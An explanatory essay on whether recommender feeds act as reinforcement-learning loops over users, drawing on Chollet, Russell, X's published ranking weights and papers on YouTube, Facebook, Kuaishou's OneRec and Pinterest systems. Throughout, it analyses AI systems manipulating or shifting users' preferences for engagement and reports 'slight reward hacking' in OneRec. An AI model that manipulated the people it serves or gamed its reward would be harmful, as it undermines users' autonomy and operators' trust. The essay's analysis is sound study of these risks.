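# Recommender feeds as reinforcement-learning loops over human behaviour

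## The worry, and how a feed works

A recommender feed is a stream of posts or videos that a ranking system selects and orders for one user. X, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all have one. When a user opens the app, the system picks a few dozen items from an enormous stock, largely by predicting how that user will react to each, and then records the reactions. The industry calls clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits "engagement". Companies use engagement to decide what a user sees next and to judge how well the ranking system works.

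A feed therefore observes people and controls a fair part of what they read. Some AI researchers think this combination is more dangerous than either power alone, because whoever holds both can try something on a person, look at the result and adjust. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score, has the same structure. These researchers worry that a feed could become a loop of this kind, adjusting human beliefs and habits.

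### Steering and side effects

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras and worked at Google at the time, made an early version of the argument in the essay "What Worries Me About AI". His website dates the essay to 28 March 2018 and summarizes it as advice to companies: "Don't use AI as a tool to manipulate your users". Chollet argues that a company that can both measure people closely and control the information they see can observe their opinions, adjust what it shows them, and repeat until the opinions or behaviour it wants appear.

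In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet called this "a sort of reinforcement loop for human behavior". In his account, the operator observes a person's state of mind, predicts how different pieces of content would change it, and shows the one that moves it in the desired direction. Software can do this continuously for whole populations, and Chollet thought the AI of the day was already good enough. The operator can choose which news a person sees, but can also influence them through other users. If someone posts a political opinion that the operator wants to strengthen, the feed shows the post to people who will agree and like it. If the operator wants to weaken the opinion, the feed shows the post to opponents, whose attacks make the person hesitate to post it again. Nobody has to write propaganda for this to work, because the users' reactions are sincere.

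Fridman suggested that a platform could take party allegiance as its target and turn everybody into a Republican or a Democrat, and Chollet agreed. That is a very strong claim, and Chollet offered no measurement to support it. He described a mechanism without showing how much it influences real people.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a different claim in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell described a system designed only to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on the items it presents. Neither the system nor its owner has any political aim. Russell argued that such a system gets more clicks by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable, then showing them items they are very likely to click, than by supplying what they already like. In Russell's account, people with more extreme political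 views click more predictably, so the system tends to push users towards the extremes.

Some invented numbers show the logic. A reader with broad and changeable tastes clicks on 30 of every 100 items, because the system cannot tell which ones will catch her on a given day. After some months of a narrowing feed she cares mostly about one quarrel, and clicks on 60 of every 100 items about it. The click count has doubled although nobody at the company wanted her to care about the quarrel. (Predictability pays here only because there is something she predictably clicks. A user who ignores everything is just as predictable and earns the company nothing.)

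AI safety researchers have taken up Russell's wording. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) started from his sentence that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", where the environment is the user's mind. They treated this as a case of the observer effect, because a machine-learning system designed to learn someone's preferences often influences those preferences.

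The two arguments need different evidence, though people often conflate them. Chollet's is mainly about deliberate steering, in which an operator uses a feed to move users towards a chosen opinion or behaviour. This requires an operator with a target and some way of measuring progress towards it. Russell's is about side-effect influence, in which optimising something else, in this case clicks, changes users in ways that nobody chose as a goal. This doesn't require bad intentions, but it does require a learning process that can discover that changing users increases clicks, and researchers dispute whether ordinary feeds contain one.

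In the same interview, Chollet also said that feed algorithms "do not have any explicit political goal today" but that maximising engagement was doing damage anyway. He reasoned that false stories don't have to match reality, so they can be as outrageous as it takes to get a click. This argument is about which content ranks highest, and it would hold even if users' tastes never changed, whereas Russell's depends on those tastes changing.

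### From log to screen

Both arguments depend on what a feed does with the data it collects. This is easiest to check for X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published much of the code behind its default "For You" feed. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised the release on 10 January 2026, with updates every four weeks, and the company's engineers published the code on 20 January, as PPC Land (2026) reported. Bigger releases followed in May and August. The description published with the May code (X, 2026) explains how the system handles a request from start to finish. Many of the numbers below come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code whose author read the repository with the help of AI.

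**Logging.** When someone opens the app, the system starts building their feed by fetching a record of their recent likes, replies, shares and other actions, the accounts and topics they follow, and what it has already shown them.

**Retrieval.** No system can score every post on the platform for every visit, so X's system first gathers a few thousand candidates. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. One neural network in Phoenix turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The posts with the largest totals become candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, stale posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user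 has blocked or muted.

**Prediction.** A transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies large language models, reads the user's history and the candidate posts. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply, repost, open the author's profile, watch the video, or follow the author. It also estimates the probability that the user will tap "not interested", mute or block the author, or report the post. The May description lists fifteen such actions. By August the model was making about sixty predictions per post, according to JOPR. X says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature, so the model has to learn what is relevant from past reactions instead of using measures of relevance designed by engineers.

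**Combination.** A simple formula turns the predictions into one number:

score = Σ (weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*)

Actions that X wants more of have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The model predicts the probability of each action. The weights are numbers in a configuration file, which people at the company can change without retraining the model.

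**Adjustment and display.** The system then adjusts the summed scores. It reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% of its own, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit the rule 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^*k*, where *k* is the number of that author's posts already placed, so the multiplier never falls below 0.25. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose 25% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. The system may also raise one little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place to test how people react to it. Fifty posts remain after these steps, a separate set of visibility rules removes some of them, and about 35 appear on the screen, with advertisements in between.

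**Response and retraining.** The system logs the user's reactions, which feed back into later recommendations in two ways. The fast way leaves the model unchanged, but its input now includes what the user did a few minutes ago, so the next batch of posts is different (though a refresh within three minutes may reuse the earlier scores). The slow way is retraining. X says its transformer learns relevance from sequences of user engagement, and those sequences record reactions to posts that earlier versions of the system selected. X describes how the model runs but gives no schedule for training it, so the speed of the slow route is unknown outside the company.

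### Which weights are public

The formula reveals little without the values of its weights, which this year's releases did not include until August 2026. The May description gives only the formula and the sign of the weights. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, reported that the institute's researcher Gregor Wiedemann and other experts found the earlier publication not very meaningful, because so much depends on a model whose underlying data is unclear.

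On 13 August X added a configuration file with the working weights, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch interview in which Keith Coleman, the company's vice-president of product, said people would be "fairly shocked" by what X was releasing. A like carried a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the link to a post 20. Social Media Today listed negative weights of −234 for a report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block.

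Many online guides to "the X algorithm" still give different numbers, which come from Twitter's first code release in 2023 and describe a ranking model that X has since replaced. According to New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), a like in that release was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that the file that listed these values had already changed once shortly after publication.

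The August values are also out of date, because X keeps revising the repository, which is on the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's running log of the changes, lists the weight of a like as 0.708 by December and shows "not interested" moving from −43.2 in August through three intermediate values to −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the "not interested" penalty shrank slightly relative to a like. One "not interested" offset about 86 likes of equal probability in August and about 79 in December.

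Published code is also limited evidence of how the running system works. In the December release, X added a check for labels that mark posts as fishing for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's note, the ranking ignores predicted replies for posts with the reply label. Mick found every part of this mechanism in the public code except the last switch, and could only guess that it was on.

### Two posts, ranked

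JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. After the August release, a mistaken claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, based on dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are rare, so their predicted probabilities are tiny and need a large weight to have any effect on the result.

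The example below uses five of the August weights and leaves out every other action. The posts and probabilities are invented. Post A is a photograph of a harbour at dusk, and Post B is a provocative remark about rents. Both are original posts from accounts the viewer follows.

| Action | Weight (August 2026) | Post A: probability (invented) | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability (invented) | Post B: contribution |
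|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.002 | −0.086 | 0.004 | −0.173 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00002 | −0.005 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| **Score** | | | **0.099** | | **0.210** |

Post B scores much higher. The viewer is less than a third as likely to like it and twice as likely to dismiss it, but she is six times as likely to reply, and the likely reply adds more to the score than the other differences take away.

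The order is easily changed, though. If the model put the chance of a report at 0.0007 instead of 0.0002, a difference of one in two thousand, Post B would drop to 0.093 and fall behind. Changing the weights can also change the order. X adds a bonus of 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other. If only the harbour photographer had this mutual follow with the viewer, Post A's predicted reply would count for 0.200 instead of 0.050, its score would rise to 0.249, and the photograph would go on top. The order would have changed because of the relation between two accounts and a number that someone at X chose, without any change in the viewer or the posts.

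The operator deliberately added the bonus to an otherwise learned system to favour conversation between acquaintances. It affects behaviour, but it is far from what Chollet feared, because the formula has no term for an opinion. Political rules can enter the code elsewhere. JOPR found a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian electoral law.

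### What the log leaves out

Everything in the formula is something a person does on the app. The system does not directly measure what she believes, or whether she is glad an hour later to have seen the post. It records a furious reply the same way as a grateful one, and a link copied to mock the post among friends the same way as one copied out of admiration. If a post changes a reader's mind and she puts the phone down to think, the system records only a few seconds of viewing time. Under the August weights, each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 to the score, so it took 125 seconds to add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

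Users can object, by tapping "not interested" for example, and a survey sometimes appears at the twelfth position in the feed, but these give only limited information about what users want. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's algorithm put engagement above all else. The study's title includes the phrase "value misalignment", a mismatch that engagement data alone would not reveal.

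Chollet's loop needs to observe "the state of your mind", but a feed observes only behaviour. This is a difficulty for his argument, though perhaps not a large one, because a good deal can be inferred from behaviour. Whom a person follows and which posts she answers must be fair clues to her politics, and the model's numerical summary of a user may well encode her politics even if nobody designed it to. Chollet's example also uses a measure that any platform already has, the opinions people post. X's code includes classifiers that sort posts by category and detect spam. A classifier that sorted posts by political stance would be the same kind of component, and an operator could use it to count how many users came to express a given view. But the count would measure only what people were willing to say in public, so a user who had learned to keep quiet would look the same as one who had been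 persuaded.

This difficulty does not affect Russell's argument, because a system that profits from predictable clicks needs data only on what people click, not on what they believe.

### State, action, reward, policy, horizon

Reinforcement learning has its own names for the parts of such a loop, and each has a counterpart in a feed.

The *state* is what the system knows at the moment it has to choose. For X that means the user's engagement history, the accounts she follows and the posts available. Russell used the word more widely, for the condition of the user's mind, which the system can only guess at from the record. The *action* is what the system does, here the choice and order of some 35 posts. (The word is confusing in this setting, because X's code calls the user's likes and replies "actions" too. In reinforcement learning those belong to the environment's response.)

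The *reward* is the score the system receives after an action. X's formula uses predicted reactions, but we can substitute the real ones to calculate a reward. With the August weights, a user who liked a post and replied to it would yield 0.5 + 5 = 5.5, and one who reported it would yield −234. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in a given state, here the whole procedure of retrieving, scoring, adjusting and sorting posts.

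The *horizon* is how far into the future the rewards count that a system is trained to raise. The usual way to write the total is

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward at the next step, and so on, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. When γ is 0 only the immediate reward remains, and researchers call the system myopic.

A last invented example shows how γ can change which post the system shows. One post earns a reward of 1.0 today and leaves the user as she was, so tomorrow's feed also earns 1.0. A second post earns only 0.8 today, but it draws her into a subject she will click on eagerly, and tomorrow's feed earns 1.5. A myopic system shows the first post because it earns more today. With γ at 0.9 and a horizon of two days, the totals are 1.9 and 2.15, so the system shows the second post. Its higher total comes from the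 change in the user, which means training now rewards the system partly for changing her.

X's published formula is myopic. It adds up the likely reactions to one post on one occasion. Following the post's author changes every later feed, but the formula's term for this counts only the follow itself. Other platforms have used full reinforcement learning to train recommenders over longer horizons.

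## When ranking becomes reinforcement learning

Russell's argument applies only to systems whose training credits a recommendation with what the user later does on other items, because otherwise training can't reward the system for changing its users. X's predict-and-weight formula gives no such credit, so it is a "reinforcement-learning loop" only in a loose sense. Engineers at YouTube, Facebook, Kuaishou and Pinterest have published descriptions of systems that come closer to reinforcement learning, usually with enough detail to check how far into the future the reward extends.

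Researchers usually write a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends partly on the action. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the search for the best policy "control" and estimating how much reward a fixed policy will earn "prediction". A feed meets the strict definition of reinforcement learning if it learns a policy and counts rewards from later steps, when the user may already have changed, as part of the reward for a recommendation.

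### Four designs

The two invented posts from the last section help show how the designs differ. The first earns 1.0 today and 1.0 tomorrow. The second earns 0.8 today but 1.5 tomorrow, because it gets the user interested in a subject.

In the simplest design, supervised prediction, a model learns to forecast reactions from a log of past recommendations, and a separate formula ranks posts by those forecasts. Training rewards accuracy on a log that doesn't change while the model learns, so the model cannot improve its score by changing anybody. If it forecasts today's reactions correctly, it gives the posts 1.0 and 0.8, and the feed shows the first. It can still exploit any regularity in how people already react, such as a readiness to answer provocation.

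A contextual bandit receives information about the user (the context), picks an item and observes the reaction to that item only, so it sometimes has to show an item it is unsure about to learn how the user reacts. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti et al., 2018) describes such problems as reinforcement learning with a horizon of one. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov et al., 2026) explains that the method assumes each new context is independent of the system's earlier actions. A bandit can discover an effective provocation that no earlier system had tried, but it credits tomorrow's 1.5 to tomorrow's choice, so it too settles on the first post.

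One-step policy optimisation against a reward model uses two networks. The reward model learns from past reactions to score an item for a given user. The policy proposes items, receives their scores and shifts towards the kinds of items that score well. No user has to see the proposals, so the policy can try far more of them than a bandit could. It can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes by proposing items that the model scores too highly, which researchers call reward hacking. If the reward model scores only the immediate reaction, the policy will again favour the first post, which gets the stronger immediate reaction.

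Multi-step reinforcement learning adds discounted later rewards to the immediate one. With γ at 0.9, as before, the second post scores higher, 2.15 to 1.9. A system designed this way can exploit any change it can cause in the user that affects rewards within the horizon. Much of this is harmless, since someone who has watched the first part of a lecture may well want the second. But the calculation is the same if the first video gives someone a grievance that makes them want to watch more.

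### YouTube's candidate generator

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that YouTube's engineers trained with multi-step learning and put on the live site, where it suggested videos for the homepage and the panel beside the player. The state is a list of numbers that the network computes from the user's history, including the videos watched and the page, device and time. The action is to recommend one video out of millions. The policy gives every video a probability in each state, and the training method, REINFORCE, raises the probability of a recommended video in proportion to the reward that followed it.

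A recommended video that the user ignores gets zero reward. For other videos, the reward reflects "different user activities", which Chen and colleagues do not list. Training adds up the rewards over the 4 to 10 hours after each recommendation. The policy would therefore learn to recommend a video more if it set off a long run of viewing, but viewing a month later would not count towards the video's reward, even if the video had changed what the user wanted to watch.

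A program learning a board game can practise by playing against itself, but a recommender needs a real person's reaction to every trial. The team therefore trained mostly on logs of what older recommenders had chosen. These logs are biased, and the team used a toy problem to show how much this matters. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system favours low-reward items, showing the worst ten times as often as the best. By the paper's formula, a learner that ignores the bias ends up choosing the best item about 4.5% of the time, exactly as often as the worst, because the best item's high reward and its rarity in the log cancel out.

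The remedy is to multiply each logged example by a ratio:

weight = π(*a* | *s*) / β(*a* | *s*)

π is the probability that the new policy would choose video *a* in state *s*, and β is the probability that the older systems would have chosen it. If those probabilities are 3% and 1%, the example counts three times. In the toy problem, a learner with these weights finds the best item and always picks it. YouTube could not log the older systems' probabilities, so a second part of the network estimated them. The team capped the ratio π/β at about 20 to stop a few examples from dominating.

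This weight covers only the current choice. An exact correction would also need a ratio for every later recommendation in the evening, but multiplying many ratios makes the estimates very unstable, so the team dropped the later ones. A video's credit therefore reflects the viewing that followed under the older recommenders' later choices. The policy can learn that a certain video tends to begin a long evening of viewing, but it is unlikely to learn that a video leads to more viewing only when followed by another that the older systems rarely showed.

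A second correction accounts for YouTube showing a page of videos at once. It multiplies each update by *K*(1 − π)^(*K*−1), where *K* is the number of videos the system draws (16 in the main test) and π is the video's current probability. A good video with a tiny probability gets almost 16 times the usual update. The factor falls to about 3.3 at a probability of 0.1 and below 0.1 at a probability of 0.3, so training almost stops raising that video's probability and leaves room for others.

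In live tests, data from deliberately varied recommendations raised viewing time by 0.07%. The ratio weights made no significant difference to viewing time, though people watched 0.53% more videos. The correction for whole pages then raised viewing time by 0.85%. These gains can't be added together, because each new version trained on data from the one before. The tests also don't show how much the long horizon contributed, because both groups in every test used the same reward. They measured the effect of better corrections, without comparing several hours of reward with a single click.

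This policy was also only one of many candidate generators, and a separate model scored and ordered what they supplied. The paper therefore shows that multi-step reinforcement learning shaped part of a major feed in 2018, but it can't be used to infer what YouTube runs now.

### Facebook's notifications

Facebook used multi-step learning for the smaller decision of whether to send someone a notification. Its earlier system resembled X's ranking formula. Supervised models predicted clicks and "meaningful interactions", and the system used a weighted sum of these predictions to choose what to send. Gauci and colleagues found that this approach missed effects that appeared long after the decision. It also could not separate what a notification caused from what the person would have done anyway.

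The replacement uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each possible action. Q(send) is the estimate if the system sends the notification, and Q(drop) is the estimate if it doesn't. The system sends the notification when Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by more than a threshold. Activity on Facebook earns reward, and each notification carries a penalty. The engineers kept adjusting the threshold so that the new policy sent and dropped notifications in about the same proportions as the old one, which suggests that any gain came from better choices rather than from sending more. They reported a significant improvement in activity but gave no percentage.

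A second model decided on notifications for people who run Facebook pages. Its training data covered several weeks so that it could find administrators whom notifications would help keep active. This is the longest time horizon of any deployed system discussed here, and the behaviour involved is a habit of coming back. However, the paper does not describe using the method to rank the main feed.

The same engineers built a check for whether a problem is sequential. They fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the action, then blank out one input at a time and measure how much the predictions worsen. If no feature of the state helps to predict the next state, there is no sequential structure for multi-step learning to use. They also look for a feature that the system's actions change and that predicts reward.

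That second condition is close to a measurable version of Russell's premise, because something about the user has to respond to the system's choices and then affect later engagement. A positive result still wouldn't show that the user's preferences had shifted, since the feature might just be the number of notifications they received that week.

### Kuaishou's OneRec

The most detailed recent case comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes how the team replaced the usual chain of retrieval and ranking stages with one network that generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. The network represents each video by three tokens, from coarse to fine, and learns to produce the tokens of a suitable next video. The team tested it on the main Kuaishou feed and on Kuaishou Lite, which together have 400 million daily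 users, then expanded it to about 25% of queries.

A network that only learns from past recommendations tends to reproduce the system that made them. To get beyond this, the team added reinforcement learning. For 1% of the users in this stage of training, the current model generates 512 candidate videos each. A reward model gives every candidate a "P-Score", a single number that it learns from several reactions at once, such as clicks, likes and long views. The training then compares the candidates with one another:

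*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all *r*) / standard deviation of all *r*

Here *r*ᵢ is the P-Score of candidate *i*. The model becomes more likely to generate candidates with a positive *A* and less likely to generate those with a negative one.

With this formula, OneRec performs one-step policy optimisation against a reward model. Each reward concerns one user and one video, and the mean is taken over alternatives for the same moment. No term adds rewards from later videos, requests or days. OneRec can process a history of up to 100,000 videos, but a longer history does not add future rewards to the formula. Matveev and colleagues likewise conclude that OneRec learns to agree with its reward model and does not optimise long-term reward.

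OneRec's published gains in app stay time, 0.54% on Kuaishou and 1.24% on Kuaishou Lite, come from a one-week test on 5% of traffic. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of them, because the tested version also used the reward model to choose among the generated videos before display. Without that step, the gains were 0.01% and 0.06%, below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as meaningful. In a separate comparison of OneRec with and without P-Score training, reinforcement learning added 0.26% and 0.22%. Kuaishou trained the system on single videos but judged it partly by a seven-day measure of whether users stay with the app, which rose by 0.05% and 0.08%.

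While tuning the method, the engineers used a simpler reward, the predicted probability that a user would view the video. When the model trained on its own current proposals instead of those of a fixed earlier version, this predicted score rose by 5.61%, but app stay time rose by only 0.04%. The engineers attributed the gap to "slight reward hacking", a weakness one would expect of this design.

Another example is closer to Chollet's worry about operators. Without a filter, OneRec showed more videos from what the team calls viral content farms, which mostly repurpose and clip existing videos. The engineers set a target share for such videos and multiplied these videos' reward by a factor below 1 whenever their share exceeded it. Exposure to them fell by 9.59%, while watch time and app stay time held steady. The same formula would work for any category a classifier can recognise, so an operator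 can favour or suppress a kind of content by editing the reward, even in a one-step system. The test did not measure whether a change in exposure affects opinions.

The next version, described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025), switched to rewards based on real playing time and real dislikes. People naturally spend longer on longer videos, so the system compares each playing time with the same user's record on videos of similar length. The top quarter of results in a training batch count as +1, a dislike counts as −1, and the system discards the rest. Because the rewards now come from users' reactions to videos they were shown, OneRec-V2 is nearer to a contextual bandit, though its horizon is still one video. The team listed as a limitation that its rules link short-term and long-term returns, but the model does not optimise long-term value directly. It named "self-reinforcement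 towards long-term value" as a direction for future work.

OneRec-V2 also trains partly on reactions to its own recommendations. In one experiment, a version trained only on the older pipeline's recommendations drew about 5% fewer comments on the main Kuaishou app than the first OneRec. When the training data included OneRec's own recommendations, comments rose by 6.4%. Compared with the first version, the finished system raised app stay time by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite.

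In a smaller test, OneRec-V2 handled every request in the group. Comments rose by 29% on the main app, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% there and by 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. The OneRec Team treated the drop as a serious problem for the platform. A system that counts one video at a time can evidently change much of what a whole population sees.

Kuaishou has since extended the OneRec family to live-streaming, advertising and e-commerce. The OneRec Team (2026), in *OneReason Technical Report*, added written reasoning before each recommendation and used reinforcement learning as one stage of training. In some of the report's benchmark tasks, the model has to trace how a user's interest in a topic developed. A system that planned how to change users' interests would need that skill, but in the benchmark's recommendation tasks the model only has to predict which items the user will engage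 with next. Matveev and colleagues make a similar point about OneRec-Think, an earlier reasoning model in the family, whose reinforcement learning served mainly to predict the next interaction.

### Rewards that cover a session

Matveev and colleagues, most of them at AI VK in Moscow, trained a recommender to optimize over a longer horizon than OneRec does. They used a public dataset of five billion interactions with a music service. Each action is the choice of the next track. A like earns 1 point, and listening earns up to 0.1 more, depending on how much of the track the user hears. The reward for a recommendation also includes rewards from later tracks in the same unbroken run of recommendations, discounted by a factor γ of 0.9 per track. A like on the next track therefore counts for 0.9, and a like ten tracks later for about 0.35.

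They also restored some of the ratios that YouTube's engineers had dropped. Their method can weight a recommendation by up to ten successive choices, which better reflects what would follow under the new policy. In one estimate, which combined logged sessions with a simulated listener, the method earned a reward of 0.631 per session, compared with 0.618 for a supervised model trained only on positive reactions. The difference of about 2% comes entirely from old data, since the team ran no live test.

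Their second experiment adds planning at the moment of recommendation. The system generates several sequences of eight tracks, predicts how the listener would respond to each, and plays the first track of the most promising one. With planning, the supervised model about matched the one trained by reinforcement learning. A recommender trained only on short-term outcomes can therefore still plan further ahead when it runs. This is weak evidence that real listeners would respond as predicted, because the same simulated listener was used both to choose the sequences and to evaluate them.

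Pinterest's engineers extended the horizon without using a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) aim for retention, meaning that users keep coming back. They could write retention as a discounted sum of return visits, but these visits are rare, come late and are hard to trace to any one recommendation. So they looked for behaviour within a session that predicts return visits.

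The team studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked at which behaviour on a given day predicted being active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% became that active. Saving images and following one image (a "Pin") to related ones, which the team calls a "rabbit hole", predicted the increase. Light contact with many categories did not, once the analysis accounted for how much each person had seen. The team notes that some of this evidence is observational, so it cannot show that deeper sessions cause people to return.

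The label for a recommended Pin then includes what the user did afterwards:

*R* = Σ γ^(*i*−1) *r*ᵢ

The sum runs from the next event to the end of the session, and *r*ᵢ is positive for actions such as saves, downloads and screenshots. A supervised model learns to predict this total, and the ranking formula adds the prediction to its forecasts of immediate reactions.

This blurs the line between supervised prediction and reinforcement learning. Suppose a supervised model predicts today's reward plus 0.9 times tomorrow's for the two invented posts. Its predictions are 1.9 and 2.15, so the feed shows the second post. The model has only made an accurate forecast, but the ranking now favours a post that scores higher because it changes the user. For Russell's argument, the period the label covers matters more than whether the algorithm is called reinforcement learning.

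Another of Pinterest's rewards, which is even more relevant to preference shift, counts a success when a user engages with a Pin unlike all of her established interests, as measured by embedding similarity. The engineers doubled the weight of such examples in training. In the live test, the share of weekly users who engaged in two or more kinds of use rose by 0.18%, and time spent rose by 0.15%. Pinterest is deliberately rewarding its system for widening what people do on the site. It cannot tell from the data whether an interest is new or one it had failed to notice. Many users would welcome either, but the system would get as much credit for creating an interest as for finding one.

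The reward for deeper sessions raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%, and weekly active users by 0.1%. Pinterest has since applied the framework to its home feed, related Pins, search and notifications. The training label for deeper engagement covers only what happens within the session, but the engineers chose labels that predicted weekly retention and adjusted the weights with retention in mind.

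### Which systems fit the definition

For each system, the table lists the period over which training counts reward and, separately, the metric the company or research team used to judge the system.

| System | What it chooses | Design | Period the reward covers | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube candidate generator (2018) | Videos for a separate ranker | Multi-step reinforcement learning | 4–10 hours | Viewing time |
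| Facebook notifications (2018) | Send or drop | Multi-step reinforcement learning | Later activity; several weeks of data for page administrators | Activity and meaningful interactions |
| OneRec (2025) | Videos | One-step, against a reward model | One video | App stay time, seven-day retention |
| OneRec-V2 (2025) | Videos | One-step, on real reactions | One video | App stay time, seven-day retention |
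| Music recommender from AI VK (2026) | Tracks | Multi-step reinforcement learning | One session | Estimated reward; no live test |
| Pinterest (2026) | Pins, search results, notifications | Supervised prediction of later engagement | Rest of the session | Successful sessions, time spent, weekly users |

Only YouTube's generator meets the strict definition within a feed, and it was used alongside other models for the same task. Facebook's notification system also meets it, but outside the feed. OneRec uses reinforcement learning methods but has a horizon of one, and X's published ranking formula has neither a learned policy nor a later reward. The algorithm behind Pinterest's models does not meet the definition, but their labels give them something close to a multi-step objective. Every deployed system here meets the looser definition, since each acts on people, records their responses and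 adjusts.

None of these papers covers TikTok, Instagram, Facebook's main feed or YouTube as it runs today. Chen and colleagues do not give the weights inside YouTube's reward, and Gauci and colleagues give no discount factor for Facebook's notifications. To place any of these feeds between ranking and reinforcement learning, an outsider would need to know which reactions its training counts and how long after a recommendation it keeps counting them.

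The feed rewards described above cover at most an evening of viewing or a session on Pinterest, and political views probably take longer than that to change. These systems are therefore unlikely to plan a user's drift over months. Others may look further ahead, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that used reinforcement learning to optimise retention itself, where the reward depends on later visits. A smaller effect is possible even within one evening. YouTube's 2018 reward would reinforce a shift in taste that began to increase the reward that evening, and the taste could last long after the period the reward covered.

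## The incentive to change the user

A long horizon lets training reward a system for changing its users, but only if the change increases total clicks within that horizon. The posts that change people are often not the ones they most like to click on, so showing them reduces clicks at first. The changed users then have to click enough more to make up the loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a user clicks on posts that share her politics ("aligned" posts) with probability 0.4 and on opposing posts with probability 0.1. Opposing posts annoy her and harden her views, so each one raises her probability of clicking on every later aligned post by 0.02. The feed has 30 slots to fill. The numbers are invented.

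If the feed shows only aligned posts, the expected number of clicks is 30 × 0.4 = 12. If it shows *k* opposing posts first, she clicks on 0.1*k* of those on average, and then on each of the 30 − *k* aligned posts with probability 0.4 + 0.02*k*. The expected total is

0.1*k* + (30 − *k*)(0.4 + 0.02*k*) = 12 + 0.3*k* − 0.02*k*²

| Opposing posts shown first | Clicks on them | Later probability of an aligned click | Clicks on aligned posts | Total |
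|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 12.48 | 12.88 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 12.42 | 13.12 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 12.32 | 13.12 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 10.50 | 12.00 |

The total peaks at seven or eight opposing posts, about 9% above the total from showing her what she already likes. Beyond that, too few slots remain to benefit from the change, and at fifteen the gain is gone. The opposing posts have to come early, because one in the last slot changes her too late to raise the total.

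A shorter horizon removes the gain. Each opposing post loses 0.3 of a click immediately and adds 0.02 in every later slot, so it raises the total only if more than 15 slots follow it. Over 10 slots the total is 4 − 0.1*k* − 0.02*k*², which falls with every opposing post. A myopic learner compares only the immediate expected clicks, 0.4 and 0.1, so it chooses the aligned post every time.

Discounting works in the same way. The music recommender from AI VK uses a γ of 0.9 per item. At that value, a gain of 0.02 clicks on every later item, without end, is worth only 0.18 of a click today. Showing the opposing post increases the discounted total of clicks only if γ is above about 0.94.

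Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call the clicks lost along the way the "opportunity cost" of influence. In their toy example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first piece of conspiracy content at −100 but each later piece at +100, because his views have changed. Influencing him therefore increases total reward on any horizon longer than two steps. The researchers also prove a more general result for simple models with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way switch between them. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch, every optimal policy causes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

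The result depends on whether recommendations are rated by the user's original preferences or their current ones. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning counts each click when it happens, so the score reflects the user's preferences at that time. Bob's original dislike of conspiracy theories therefore counts only against the first recommendation.

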